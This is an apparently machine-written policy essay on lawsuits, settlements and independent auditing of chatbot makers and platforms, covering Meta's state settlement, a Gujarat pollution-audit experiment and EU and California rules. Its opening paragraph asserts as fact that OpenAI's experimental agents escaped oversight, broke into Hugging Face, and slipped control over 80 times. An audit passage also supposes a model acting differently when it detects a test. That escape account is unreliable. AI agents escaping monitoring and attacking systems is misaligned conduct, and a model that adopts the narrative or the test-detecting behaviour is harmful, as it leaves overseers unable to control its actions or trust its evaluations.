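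California's November suit is about a different harm, a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's experimental agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But its claim about safety statements shows what a stronger deception case looks like. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, yet ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Lawyers can check a promise of constant oversight against monitoring logs, which they can't do with a statement that safety is core to a company's mission.

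### The defences

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida issued the best-known ruling on these defences in a chatbot case. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies over her son's suicide, and the judge let most of the case proceed, including a claim under the consumer-protection law that Florida now uses against OpenAI. She ruled only on whether Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a case. The parties later settled, so no jury tested the evidence and no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

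A company can argue that something other than its chatbot caused the injury. In three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In Garcia's case, the judge did not accept, at an early stage, that the suicide relieved the defendants of responsibility.

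A state bringing a deception claim has to show that a statement was likely to mislead, not that ChatGPT caused a death, so causation is less of an obstacle. An unfairness claim does require showing that the practice caused an injury. OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in distress can't prove that, because they have no comparison group. An enforcer might do better with a smaller injury that it can measure, such as the money users spent on subscriptions because of misleading replies.

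OpenAI also argues in the shooting cases that ChatGPT is not a product. That argument could defeat a product-liability claim, but it should matter much less under Florida's consumer law, which covers services as well as goods. The judge in Garcia treated Character.AI as a product where the complaint concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in its replies.

The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements, so it gives a developer little defense against a claim about its advertising. It matters more when a state objects to the chatbot's replies. The judge in Garcia's case said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, which left the question open. In one of the shooting cases, a victim's widow has argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield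 OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

The defence is likely to be stronger against an order that ChatGPT must disagree with users more often than against an order to stop pleading with users who say goodbye. The first would require a court to supervise opinions, while the second looks more like ordinary regulation of sales tactics.

**Platform immunity.** Section 230, a 1996 federal law, bars treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provides. It protects Facebook when a user posts something defamatory. The law fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the replies. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Garcia's case. A company could still argue that its model only rearranges what other people wrote, and no court appears to have settled the question.

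The immunity has mattered more for social media. In October 2024, the federal judge hearing the states' case against Meta held that the immunity blocked parts of their claims about harmful design, but she let most of the deception claims proceed. The immunity covers information that comes from someone else, so it did not protect Meta's statements about its own safety. This is another reason enforcers build their cases on what a company said.

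**Vague claims.** Courts generally treat vague praise, or puffery, as opinion that no reasonable buyer relies on. Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" is probably puffery. The statement that safety is core to OpenAI's mission may be too, although a court could find that repeated reassurance to parents amounts to a factual claim. Garcia's case did not properly test the puffery defence, because her consumer claim relied on specific, false claims by chatbots that they were real people and therapists.

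The defence gives companies an incentive to be vague. OpenAI's claim that 97% of replies on a test were acceptable is specific enough to be proved wrong, while a promise to care deeply about users is not. A lawyer concerned only with avoiding liability would advise publishing the promise and leaving out the number.

### Verdicts against Meta

No state's case against a chatbot maker over these harms appears to have reached a verdict, so social media cases are the best guide to possible penalties. In 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act and failed to protect children from sexual exploitation. The jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total, according to PC Gamer's *Meta to pay $375 million for 'thousands' of children's safety violations*. That implies 75,000 violations. A further $567 million was awarded for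 abatement, meaning work to undo a public nuisance.

How a court counts violations can affect the total penalty more than the maximum per violation does. Under Florida's limit of $10,000 per violation, a company that ran 100 misleading advertisements would owe at most $1 million if each advertisement counted as one violation. If a million people saw the advertisements and each viewer counted as one violation, the maximum would be $10 billion.

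Individuals have won much smaller sums. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded about $6 million to a young woman who said that Instagram and YouTube had harmed her from childhood. Meta settled the first school district's case before trial in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026). But thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue, as EPIC notes, so even modest awards could add up to a large sum.

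### Meta's settlement with the states

The largest result came from a suit that a group of states filed against Meta in October 2023. The states alleged that Meta had misled the public about the dangers of Facebook and Instagram to young people and had collected data from children under 13. Meta replied that its actions had always been reasonable and lawful. The two sides negotiated for more than two years, according to their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026).

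The judge planned to decide the claims herself, with eight jurors advising her. In May 2026, she was concerned that the states had still not said how much money they wanted (Atkins, *Meta To Head To Aug. Advisory Trial In States' Addiction MDL*, 2026). The trial began on 18 August with the claims of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. The parties settled in its second week (Calvert, *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, 2026). On 26 August, the judge approved a *consent judgment* (a settlement that a court enters and can enforce) covering 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories (Mealey's, *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL*, 2026).

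To approve the agreement, the judge had to find that it was fair, reasonable and equitable and did not violate the law or public policy. She did not have to decide whether Meta had deceived anyone. The states gained money and changes to the product without the risk of an appeal, but they gave up a ruling that other enforcers could have cited.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6am, and only a parent can lift either. Meta must hide the number of likes from these users, improve its age checks and accept an independent auditor. It must also stop making false or misleading statements about its safety features. Consumer law already forbade such statements, but making them now would also breach a court order,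 which gives the states a quicker way to act.

Press totals for the payment differ because some include a separate agreement with Texas. New Jersey's attorney general, who helped lead the case, gave a range of $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. Meta's figure is about $18 billion, and AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) gives the same total for the two agreements together. Of the $18 billion, $12.7 billion is firm and $5.3 billion depends on two conditions, according to AWP Alliance News' *Meta Platforms to pay up to USD18 billion* (2026). Meta will pay in annual instalments over ten years.

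### Whether the payments deter

Meta's revenue in 2025 was just over $200 billion. Assuming equal instalments, the multistate settlement costs it the following.

| | Total | Per year | Share of 2025 revenue | Equivalent in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $12.1 billion | $1.21 billion | 0.6% | About two days |
| Maximum | $17.1 billion | $1.71 billion | 0.9% | About three days |

The share will shrink if Meta keeps growing. Spreading out the payments also reduces their present value. At a discount rate of 8% a year, ten annual payments of $1.71 billion are worth about $11.5 billion now. Some of the money settles a different matter, since the Wisconsin DOJ says the settlement includes a payment arising from Meta's sharing of nonpublic information about Facebook.

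New Mexico won much more per resident by going to trial than the states that settled. Its two awards total $942 million, or roughly $440 per resident, while the multistate settlement pays at most about $60 per resident. If every state had won as much per person as New Mexico, Meta would have owed about $125 billion. The New Mexico awards could shrink on appeal, and states that settle early avoid years of delay, but the difference suggests that Meta paid far less than its worst case.

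A penalty can deter even if it is a small share of revenue, because deterrence depends on how the penalty compares with the profit from the conduct. Suppose, for illustration, that the practices the states complained about raised Meta's revenue by 1% for ten years, that its revenue averaged $100 billion a year, and that 40% of the extra revenue was profit. The practices would have earned Meta $4 billion. Meta would have done better to avoid the practices if it thought the chance of having to make a payment worth $11.5 billion was above 35%. If the practices had raised revenue by 5%, they would have earned $20 billion and been profitable even if Meta was certain to have to pay.

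Nobody outside Meta can say which case is closer to the truth. An enforcer that wants to deter these practices should therefore obtain the A/B tests showing how much each one increased use, and base its demand on the results. The judge's complaint that the states had not specified their damages suggests that this is difficult, or that the states started late.

The settlement probably changes what companies expect. In 2024, Meta's staff expected penalties of at most $1 billion over scam advertisements. A company making a similar calculation now would have to consider a payment more than ten times as large.

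The limits on teenagers' use may cost Meta more than the cash payment, because Meta earns no advertising revenue from time teenagers spend elsewhere. Some of that time will go to competitors. Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, and the settlement lowers Meta's daily limit for teenagers to one hour if other platforms agree to similar terms. The states therefore have a reason to pursue the other platforms, since a rule for Meta alone may simply move teenagers to a different app.

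A payment of this size, $1.71 billion a year, would take about 3.4% of OpenAI's revenue, roughly four times the share it takes of Meta's. Because OpenAI is preparing to list its shares, the suits could also affect its decisions well before any verdict.

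## Setting up an audit that the audited company does not control

Meta's settlement with the states provides for an *independent auditor*, an outside examiner who checks a company's conduct or claims and has no stake in the result. Few auditors fully fit that definition, because the company usually chooses and pays them and can replace them for the next audit. An auditor who wants to keep the client therefore has a reason to be lenient, so the audit can repeat the conflict of interest it is supposed to correct.

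### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, the state had required each factory with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from a licensed auditor, who visited three times a year to measure emissions from its chimneys and drains. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor.

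Gujarat already had rules to keep auditors honest. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could take on at most 15 factories. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate. These rules seem not to have worked. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

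The researchers randomly put 233 of 473 factories under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor by lot.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
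4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' readings earned more.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the college's reading from the auditor's for each pollutant and divided the result by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings. They then averaged the scores for water and air. A score of zero meant the two agreed, and a negative score meant the auditor made the factory look cleaner than it was. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

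Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked factories under the old system, which the auditors did not expect. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors had reported 93% of these factories within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Suspiciously, about 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

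Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new one. The same firms changed their behaviour when their incentives changed, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall came from water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues connect this pattern to the regulator's penalties, which were harshest for factories far above the limit. Those factories therefore had the most to fear from an honest report. The threat was real, because the regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the factories in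 the year before the experiment.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the factories under the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped on their own, but the researchers did not randomise the bonuses. The changes probably depend on each other. If factories still choose their auditors, an auditor's reputation for leniency brings in business even when someone rechecks a few readings. A factory can also pay its auditor privately for a good report if an official assigns the auditors but nobody rechecks their readings.

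### What carries over to chatbots

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. But an AI company's auditor has the same incentive to please the client in order to win future business. A regulator could copy most of the system by keeping a list of qualified auditors, randomly assigning one to each company, and paying them a fixed fee from an industry levy.

An audit of a chatbot is harder to recheck than an audit of a chimney's emissions. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI often disagreed. A regulator that punished auditors whenever a recheck gave a different result would also punish honest auditors.

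The solution is to compare totals over many cases. Suppose an auditor and a second team judge the same 1,000 conversations and disagree on 250 of them. If the disagreements are random, about half will go each way, and the two counts of harmful conversations will usually differ by no more than about 32 (twice the square root of 250). If 300 are actually harmful and a lenient auditor marks a fifth of those as harmless, the auditor's count will be about 60 too low. The second team would detect that gap even though it often disagrees with honest auditors about individual conversations.

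In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so factories could make sure their filters were running that day. This is one reason for unannounced rechecks. A chatbot can also behave differently under audit. The company could give the auditor's test accounts a more careful version of the model, or the model itself might respond differently when a conversation looks like a test. An auditor can guard against both by drawing a random sample of real conversations from the company's records, under strict privacy controls, and by opening ordinary accounts that the company can't identify.

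Another difference is the number of companies. The researchers could compare two audit systems across 473 factories, but six frontier developers are too few for that comparison. There are more companion apps. A state that required audits of a hundred of them could randomly assign auditors to half and let the rest hire their own. An independent team could then recheck the audits in both groups, which would show whether the Gujarat result holds for chatbots before the state chose a permanent system.

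Honest audits would probably have changed little in Gujarat if the regulator had not been willing to cut off a factory's power. Similarly, if a state receives an accurate report that a companion app harms its heaviest users but does not act on it, the company has no more reason to change the app than before.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

In August 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised an order settling charges that Facebook had deceived users about privacy. The order required an outside assessment of Facebook's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, subject to the FTC's approval, and paid it.

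EPIC's *FOIA Cases*, a record of the privacy group's requests for government documents, lists the first three assessments as due in 2013, 2015 and 2017. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, improperly gathered data on as many as 87 million Facebook users between 2014 and 2016, so the collection fell within the periods the assessments covered.

PwC's 2017 report nevertheless concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" for the two years to February 2017. Wccftech's *FTC and PwC's 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook Failed* points out that Facebook already knew about the misuse of its users' data by then. PwC's opinion was "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion", meaning that Facebook described its own controls and PwC assessed whether the company was following that description. PwC could miss a gap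 in the description even if it did its work carefully.

The FTC did not make up for this weakness. According to EPIC's *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*, it did not charge Facebook with any violation between 2012 and 2018, despite numerous complaints. It opened an investigation only after the scandal became public. In July 2019, the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the order repeatedly, including by letting apps collect information about their users' friends and taking inadequate steps against apps it knew were breaking its rules.

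PwC's next report was much more critical. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* describes findings including mismanaged privacy training, and says the report was in line with the FTC's conclusions. The simplest explanation is that an assessor examines a company more closely when the regulator is examining it too, although Facebook's controls may have deteriorated or PwC may have learned more about them. The firms that worked under both systems in Gujarat changed their reports in a similar way.

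The FTC's 2019 order fixed the most obvious flaw by requiring the assessor to do its own sampling and testing and forbidding it to rely mainly on management's assertions. The order also lets the FTC remove the assessor.

### Choosing and paying Meta's auditor

Meta's 2026 consent judgment, which sets out the terms for its auditor in Section III, gives Meta a say in who the auditor is. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes the requirement for a "mutually approved" auditor, whom Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six attorney general offices select together, so Meta can reject any candidate. Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack, a policy adviser at NYU Stern and a former Google product leader, describe the arrangement differently in their opinion article *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough*, writing that someone other than Meta will,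 for the first time, choose the person who examines its product design.

Giving each side a veto keeps out auditors who are obviously friendly to Meta, but it also keeps out any whom Meta expects to be strict. If TikTok, YouTube and AI companies accept similar terms, the same few audit firms will want work from them too, so the firms have a reason to seem acceptable to the whole industry. Choosing the auditor partly by lot would weaken that incentive. For instance, the committee could list ten qualified firms, let each side strike out three, and have the judge draw one of the remaining four at random.

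Meta pays the auditor. This is less dangerous than in Gujarat's old system, because Meta can't replace the auditor on its own with someone cheaper or more lenient. But Meta can still argue over the budget, and a smaller budget means fewer tests. The states could have paid the auditor out of the settlement instead. At an illustrative $20 million a year, an auditor would cost $100 million over five years, less than 1% of the minimum payment.

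### What the auditor may see and test

The auditor's access is the strongest part of the judgment. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) describes access to relevant company data, systems, records and staff, excluding legally privileged material. Bansal and Hendrix quote wording that includes raw data and internal communications. This auditor can compare the company's account with the underlying records, whereas PwC's 2017 opinion rested on Facebook's own account of its programme.

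Legal privilege could become a large exception to the auditor's access if lawyers oversee a company's safety research, as Jason Sattizahn said they did at Meta. The company can then argue that its studies of harm are privileged and withhold them. A future order could prevent this by requiring the company to keep its measurements of harm, and the A/B tests that show engagement, in records that it may not claim are privileged.

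The standard the auditor applies to Meta is weaker than its access to the company. Some terms are easy to test, such as the two-hour limit and the midnight block. Bansal and Hendrix report that within a year Meta must also be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart with a set degree of accuracy. But Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack point out that the judgment takes several key definitions from Meta. It defines age-appropriate content as whatever falls within Meta's setting for ages 13 and over, and harmful experiences as behaviours that break Meta's Community Standards. Meta could rewrite those rules, and the auditor might then have to judge the company against the new version. PwC's assessment had a similar flaw.

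The auditor also may not test whether the protections work. The Wisconsin DOJ says that the auditor and the committee will regularly assess the new features' implementation and efficacy, but the wording quoted by Bansal and Hendrix gives the auditor the access it needs to evaluate Meta's implementation. An auditor could confirm that Instagram blocks every teenager at midnight without finding out whether they sleep more or just open another app.

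Arturo Béjar, a former child-safety leader at Meta who testified at the trial, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement needed "effectiveness obligations" and that someone independent must measure the harm young people experience. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a group that campaigns to protect children from technology companies, was more hopeful and expected the auditor to make sure the protections are effective. Béjar's objection is stronger unless the committee asks for evidence about teenagers' lives, because a company can complete every item on a list while the harm continues.

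### Who reads the reports, and what follows

The auditor sends its reports to the committee and, according to OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026), has a right to communicate directly with the attorneys general, so Meta can't keep bad news from them by delaying or editing a report. The public gets much less information. Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack write that the public summary will cover how far Meta has carried out the agreement and whether it has accepted the auditor's recommendations, but that Meta may leave out anything it considers "nonpublic, proprietary, or Confidential".

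Jeff Allen, cofounder of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, told Bansal and Hendrix that parents would therefore be unable to judge from the data whether the platforms were safe enough for their children. Some secrecy may be justified because Meta's engineers may speak more openly in private and the records contain information about children. Neither reason applies to aggregate figures, such as the share of teenagers whom an age check mistakes for adults. A better rule would require Meta to publish these figures and let the committee decide which other information to withhold.

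If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it. The auditor's other recommendations are not binding. *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026) reports that the auditor and the committee will decide whether Meta is honouring the settlement. But if Meta disagrees with them, the states have to go back to the courts, which keep the power to enforce the judgment. This is a real threat, and much faster than a new lawsuit. The FTC had a similar power over Facebook from 2012 but did not use it for years, so the committee will need staff who can read a technical report and the determination to act on it.

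The auditor will produce five annual reports, but the agreement lasts ten years. Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack worry that Meta will wait for the oversight to end. Problems that the auditor finds in its last report are the hardest to deal with, because nobody will return the next year to check the repairs. The committee could have reduced this weakness by scheduling the five audits for years one, two, three, six and nine.

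Defenders of the settlement reply that critics are comparing it with an ideal. Calvert notes that both sides compromise in a settlement and that advocacy groups are rarely satisfied with the result. A trial might not have achieved more. New Mexico won at trial, but Swift reports that its court order has no comparable auditor. Olaizola Rosenblat and Bellack largely accept the point, attributing the weaknesses to the limits of any settlement with one company. They want legislation to replace the auditor with a permanent regulator, funded by annual fees from large technology companies. As with Gujarat's central pool, the companies would pay for the regulator without hiring it.

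### Whether the judgment covers Meta's chatbots

The settlement's main terms cover time limits, notifications, feeds, filters and age checks on Facebook and Instagram, but do not limit what Meta's AI chatbots may say. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said in an interview in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) that he had hoped the national deal would match his state's "direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors", which it does not.

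Some terms of the judgment may affect the chatbots indirectly. Better age checks could help Meta keep teenagers away from characters meant for adults, and time spent talking to a chatbot inside Instagram may count towards the two-hour limit. But the auditor's job is to check whether Meta complies with those terms, so it would have no clear mandate to investigate whether Meta's chatbot flatters teenagers or discourages them from leaving.

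Of these states, only New Mexico therefore has a rule for chatbots, but unlike the others it has no auditor. The states may soon try to close these gaps. *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (Whitford and Miller, 2026) quotes Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, calling chatbots "a comparable concern" on the day of the settlement. Gioino reports that Torrez was drafting legislation to extend child-safety protections to chatbots.

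A chatbot settlement would need different terms. A state can limit a teenager's hours on Instagram with one number, but a limit on flattery requires a test, a passing score and someone to decide which conversations to test. If the company writes the test, the auditor will be judging the company by the company's own standard. The states would do better to have outside researchers write the test and keep some of the questions secret.

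### Audits under EU law

The European Union requires audits of large platforms by statute, so the duty doesn't expire with a settlement. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires a yearly outside audit of each online platform and search engine that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The platform chooses and pays the auditor. The law tries to protect the auditor's independence by forbidding fees that depend on the result, barring firms that have recently sold the platform other services connected with the matters under audit, and making the platform change auditors after ten years. Gujarat's old system required a change after three years, and its auditors still filed false reports. Large accounting firms have more reputation at stake than a small environmental auditor, but a client the size of Google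 can also offer them more business.

The first audit reports came out in late 2024, and several of the largest platforms received a negative overall opinion, so auditors chosen by the company can fail it. But an auditor must give a negative overall opinion if the platform fails even one duty, so the opinion alone doesn't show whether the failure was serious. For example, a platform might fail because its database of advertisements is incomplete, even if it passes on its account of how it protects children.

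The duty most relevant to revenue-linked harm is the hardest to audit. Platforms must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include risks to minors and to people's mental wellbeing, but the law sets no numerical limit, whereas the law in Gujarat set one for each pollutant. An auditor can check whether the company wrote a risk assessment and followed its own method. To judge whether the method was any good, the auditor needs a benchmark, and much of the information about possible benchmarks comes from the company.

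The Commission has looked for addictive design itself rather than relying on the audits. It began investigating TikTok in February 2024, before the first audits were out, and in February 2026 reached the preliminary view that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay broke the law. It has powers that auditors lack, including the power to fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. After a critical audit, a platform has a month to say what it will do about the recommendations, and it may reject one if it explains why.

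Article 37 can apply to a chatbot in two ways. The Commission can designate the chatbot itself if it counts as a platform or search engine and has enough users. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold, and in early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it. The Commission can also treat a chatbot as part of a platform that is already covered. In January 2026, it opened an investigation into how X had assessed the risks of adding the chatbot Grok to its service.

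Neither way works well for companion apps. Most have far fewer than 45 million users in the EU, and private conversations with a chatbot do not fit easily into a law written for services that spread or search for other people's content. A small app whose users depend on it heavily could therefore avoid the yearly audit that a general search engine must undergo.

### Proposals for auditing AI companies

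Several proposals would create audits specifically for AI developers. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and a framework for auditing the most advanced developers. Under the framework, auditors would use confidential company information to verify a company's claims about safety and security and to compare its systems and practices with outside standards.

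AVERI's framework grades audits by how much confidence they can support. At the lowest of its four levels, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, verification is continuous and should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These grades would help readers because companies now use "external testing" to describe both a week of testing with limited access and a thorough inspection. The framework is broad enough to include social harms such as dependence, though most work on frontier auditing has focused on misuse and security.

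The framework covers what a good audit contains in more detail than how to make a company accept one. Brundage has suggested that insurers, investors and large customers could demand audits. These groups care about harms that could cost them money. An insurer that covers a developer against lawsuits would want to know about suicides, but it would have much less reason to pay for a study of people who have slowly stopped seeing their friends.

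Another group of proposals would have states license private verifiers and let them revoke those licenses. California's bill SB 813, introduced in 2025, was an early example, and the nonprofit Fathom has promoted the idea under the name "independent verification organisations". Developers could choose to be assessed by a verifier of their choice, and those that passed would get some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Supporters hope that competing private experts will keep up with the technology better than a government agency could.

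Gujarat's old system shows the risk of this design. Its private auditors were licensed and could lose their licences for false reports, but the factories chose them, so they competed on price and leniency. Legal protection would make the problem worse, since a lenient certificate would be worth more to a developer that expects lawsuits. A state could keep the licences and remove the danger by assigning the verifiers itself, paying them a fixed fee and having a second team repeat some of their work.

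Williams and Scurrell propose three stages of outside evaluation: automated simulations of users, attempts by experts to provoke failures, and monitoring after release. They consider the last stage essential for detecting harms that develop slowly, such as dependence. They cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release, which suggests that companies rarely monitor their products this way unless required to.

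Their framework is meant to suit any institution, so it doesn't specify who should appoint or pay the evaluators. They cite financial auditing, aviation and medicines as proof that industries under commercial pressure can have independent oversight. Duflo and colleagues use financial auditing as a counterexample, because the audited company hires the auditor. They note that after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left the idea out of its reforms.

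Researchers compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. AI auditors could easily end up in the first agency's position, since there are few large developers and losing one as a client would hurt an auditor's business.

### How the designs compare

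No existing design combines the best answers to all seven questions. A state could come close by assigning auditors by lot and paying them from a levy, as in Gujarat. It would also give them the access in the Meta judgment and publish their reports, as the EU does. The EU already charges very large platforms a yearly fee for its own supervision, so collecting the money is practical. Setting the standard would be hardest, because nobody has yet set a limit for flattery or dependence like the limits Gujarat's regulator had for soot.

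In the table, "strong" means the company has little influence over that part of the audit or would find it hard to evade. "Weak" means the company largely controls that part or can ignore it, and "partial" lies in between. "Open" means the rating would depend on the law or contract that put the proposal into effect. The ratings are judgments, and adding them up would be misleading because one weak rating can undo several strong ones.

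| Design choice | Gujarat reform | Facebook's 2012 order | Meta's 2026 judgment | EU Article 37 | AVERI framework | State-licensed verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | Strong: chosen by lot | Partial: company, with FTC approval | Partial: company and states jointly | Weak: company | Weak while voluntary | Weak: company, from a licensed list |
| Who pays? | Strong: central pool, fixed fee | Weak: company | Weak: company | Weak: company | Weak while voluntary | Weak: company |
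| What may it see? | Strong: takes its own readings | Weak: relied on management's description | Strong, except for privileged records | Strong: all relevant data | Strong at the higher levels | Open |
| What standard does it apply? | Strong: legal limits | Weak: company's own programme | Partial: some fixed limits, some of Meta's definitions | Partial: legal duties without numbers | Partial: company claims and outside standards | Partial: verifier's standards, approved by the state |
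| Who reads the report? | Partial: regulator | Partial: regulator | Partial: states, with a public summary | Strong: public, with redactions | Open | Open |
| What follows a bad finding? | Strong: regulator could shut off utilities | Weak in practice: no charges for years | Partial: corrective plan, then court | Partial: company must respond, and fines are possible | Weak while voluntary | Partial: loss of legal protection |
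| How long does it last? | Weak: two-year experiment | Strong: 20 years | Partial: five reports | Strong: every year, with no end date | Open | Open |

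## Writing reporting duties that companies cannot easily avoid

An auditor can examine only what a company has recorded, so lawmakers also have to decide what the company must measure and disclose, whose definitions it uses, who receives its reports and how often, and what it pays if it fails to comply. California has passed two laws on companion chatbots since 2025, and earlier drafts of both would have given outsiders more information than the final laws do.

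### How reporting duties lose their force

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report starting in July 2027. The report is limited to the number of times the company referred users to a crisis service and its procedures for handling talk of suicide. An earlier draft, available on LegiPlex, would have required companies to report how often they had detected suicidal thoughts and to undergo regular outside audits.

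A count of referrals can reward a company for missing cases. If two apps each have 10,000 users who talk about suicide, and one detects 80% of them while the other detects 40%, the first reports 8,000 referrals and the second reports 4,000, so the second looks safer because it misses more cases. The law doesn't require error rates or the number of users, and it limits the report to the items listed.

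The 2026 law, SB 1119 (Adam's Law, after Adam Raine), goes much further. From July 2027, a company must assess a companion chatbot's risks to children before releasing it or substantially modifying it. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), psychological harm counts only if it is severe, foreseeable and harmful to a "reasonable child". A company could argue that a depressed 14-year-old is not a "reasonable child".

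The company also judges whether an update changes the chatbot "materially". The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and a company could decide that none of them needed an assessment. A better rule would require an assessment for any change that raised return visits in the company's own A/B tests by more than, say, half a percentage point, however minor the engineers considered it.

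Adam's Law is weakest in its rules on who sees the results. The company keeps the risk assessment and publishes only a high-level description of its safeguards. Large companies must have an outside audit by 2029, but the Attorney General automatically receives only the company's summary of it. An officer attests to that summary, but not under penalty of perjury. The public gets a shorter summary. The Attorney General can demand the full report for cause, but the company may redact trade secrets, and the report stays confidential.

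Earlier versions of the bill required every audit report to go to the Attorney General, who had to publish an annual report on them, according to digests reproduced by CalMatters (2026). An April version would also have let qualified researchers use anonymised audit data, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. A business coalition opposed the spring version unless the legislature amended it (California Chamber of Commerce, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, 2026). OpenAI supported the final law (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). It isn't clear which objections led to which cuts.

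Audits come every two years, with an extra one before a major change that increases the risk to children. OpenAI released and withdrew its flattering update within a week, so a report every two years might never mention such an episode. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, an exemption that covers most dedicated companion apps.

The penalties in Adam's Law are better designed. A company can owe up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so a negligent violation affecting 100,000 children could cost $500 million. California's law on the most advanced AI models caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which OpenAI takes in roughly every ten minutes at its November 2026 revenue rate of about $50 billion a year.

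### Which harms the laws reach

| Law | What the company must report | Who sees it | Does it reach revenue-linked harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Crisis referrals and suicide protocols, yearly from July 2027 | State office, which posts the data | Only suicide and self-harm |
| California SB 1119 | Description of safeguards; audit summaries from large companies | Attorney General and public | Yes, for children |
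| New York companion law | No regular report | Nobody | Only suicide and self-harm, through safeguards |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, model reports, risk summaries and critical incidents | Public and state emergency office | No, catastrophic risks only |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with incidents due in 72 hours | Public and state regulator | No, catastrophic risks only |
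| EU AI Act and code of practice | Risk assessments and serious incidents for the most powerful models | EU's AI Office | Partly |

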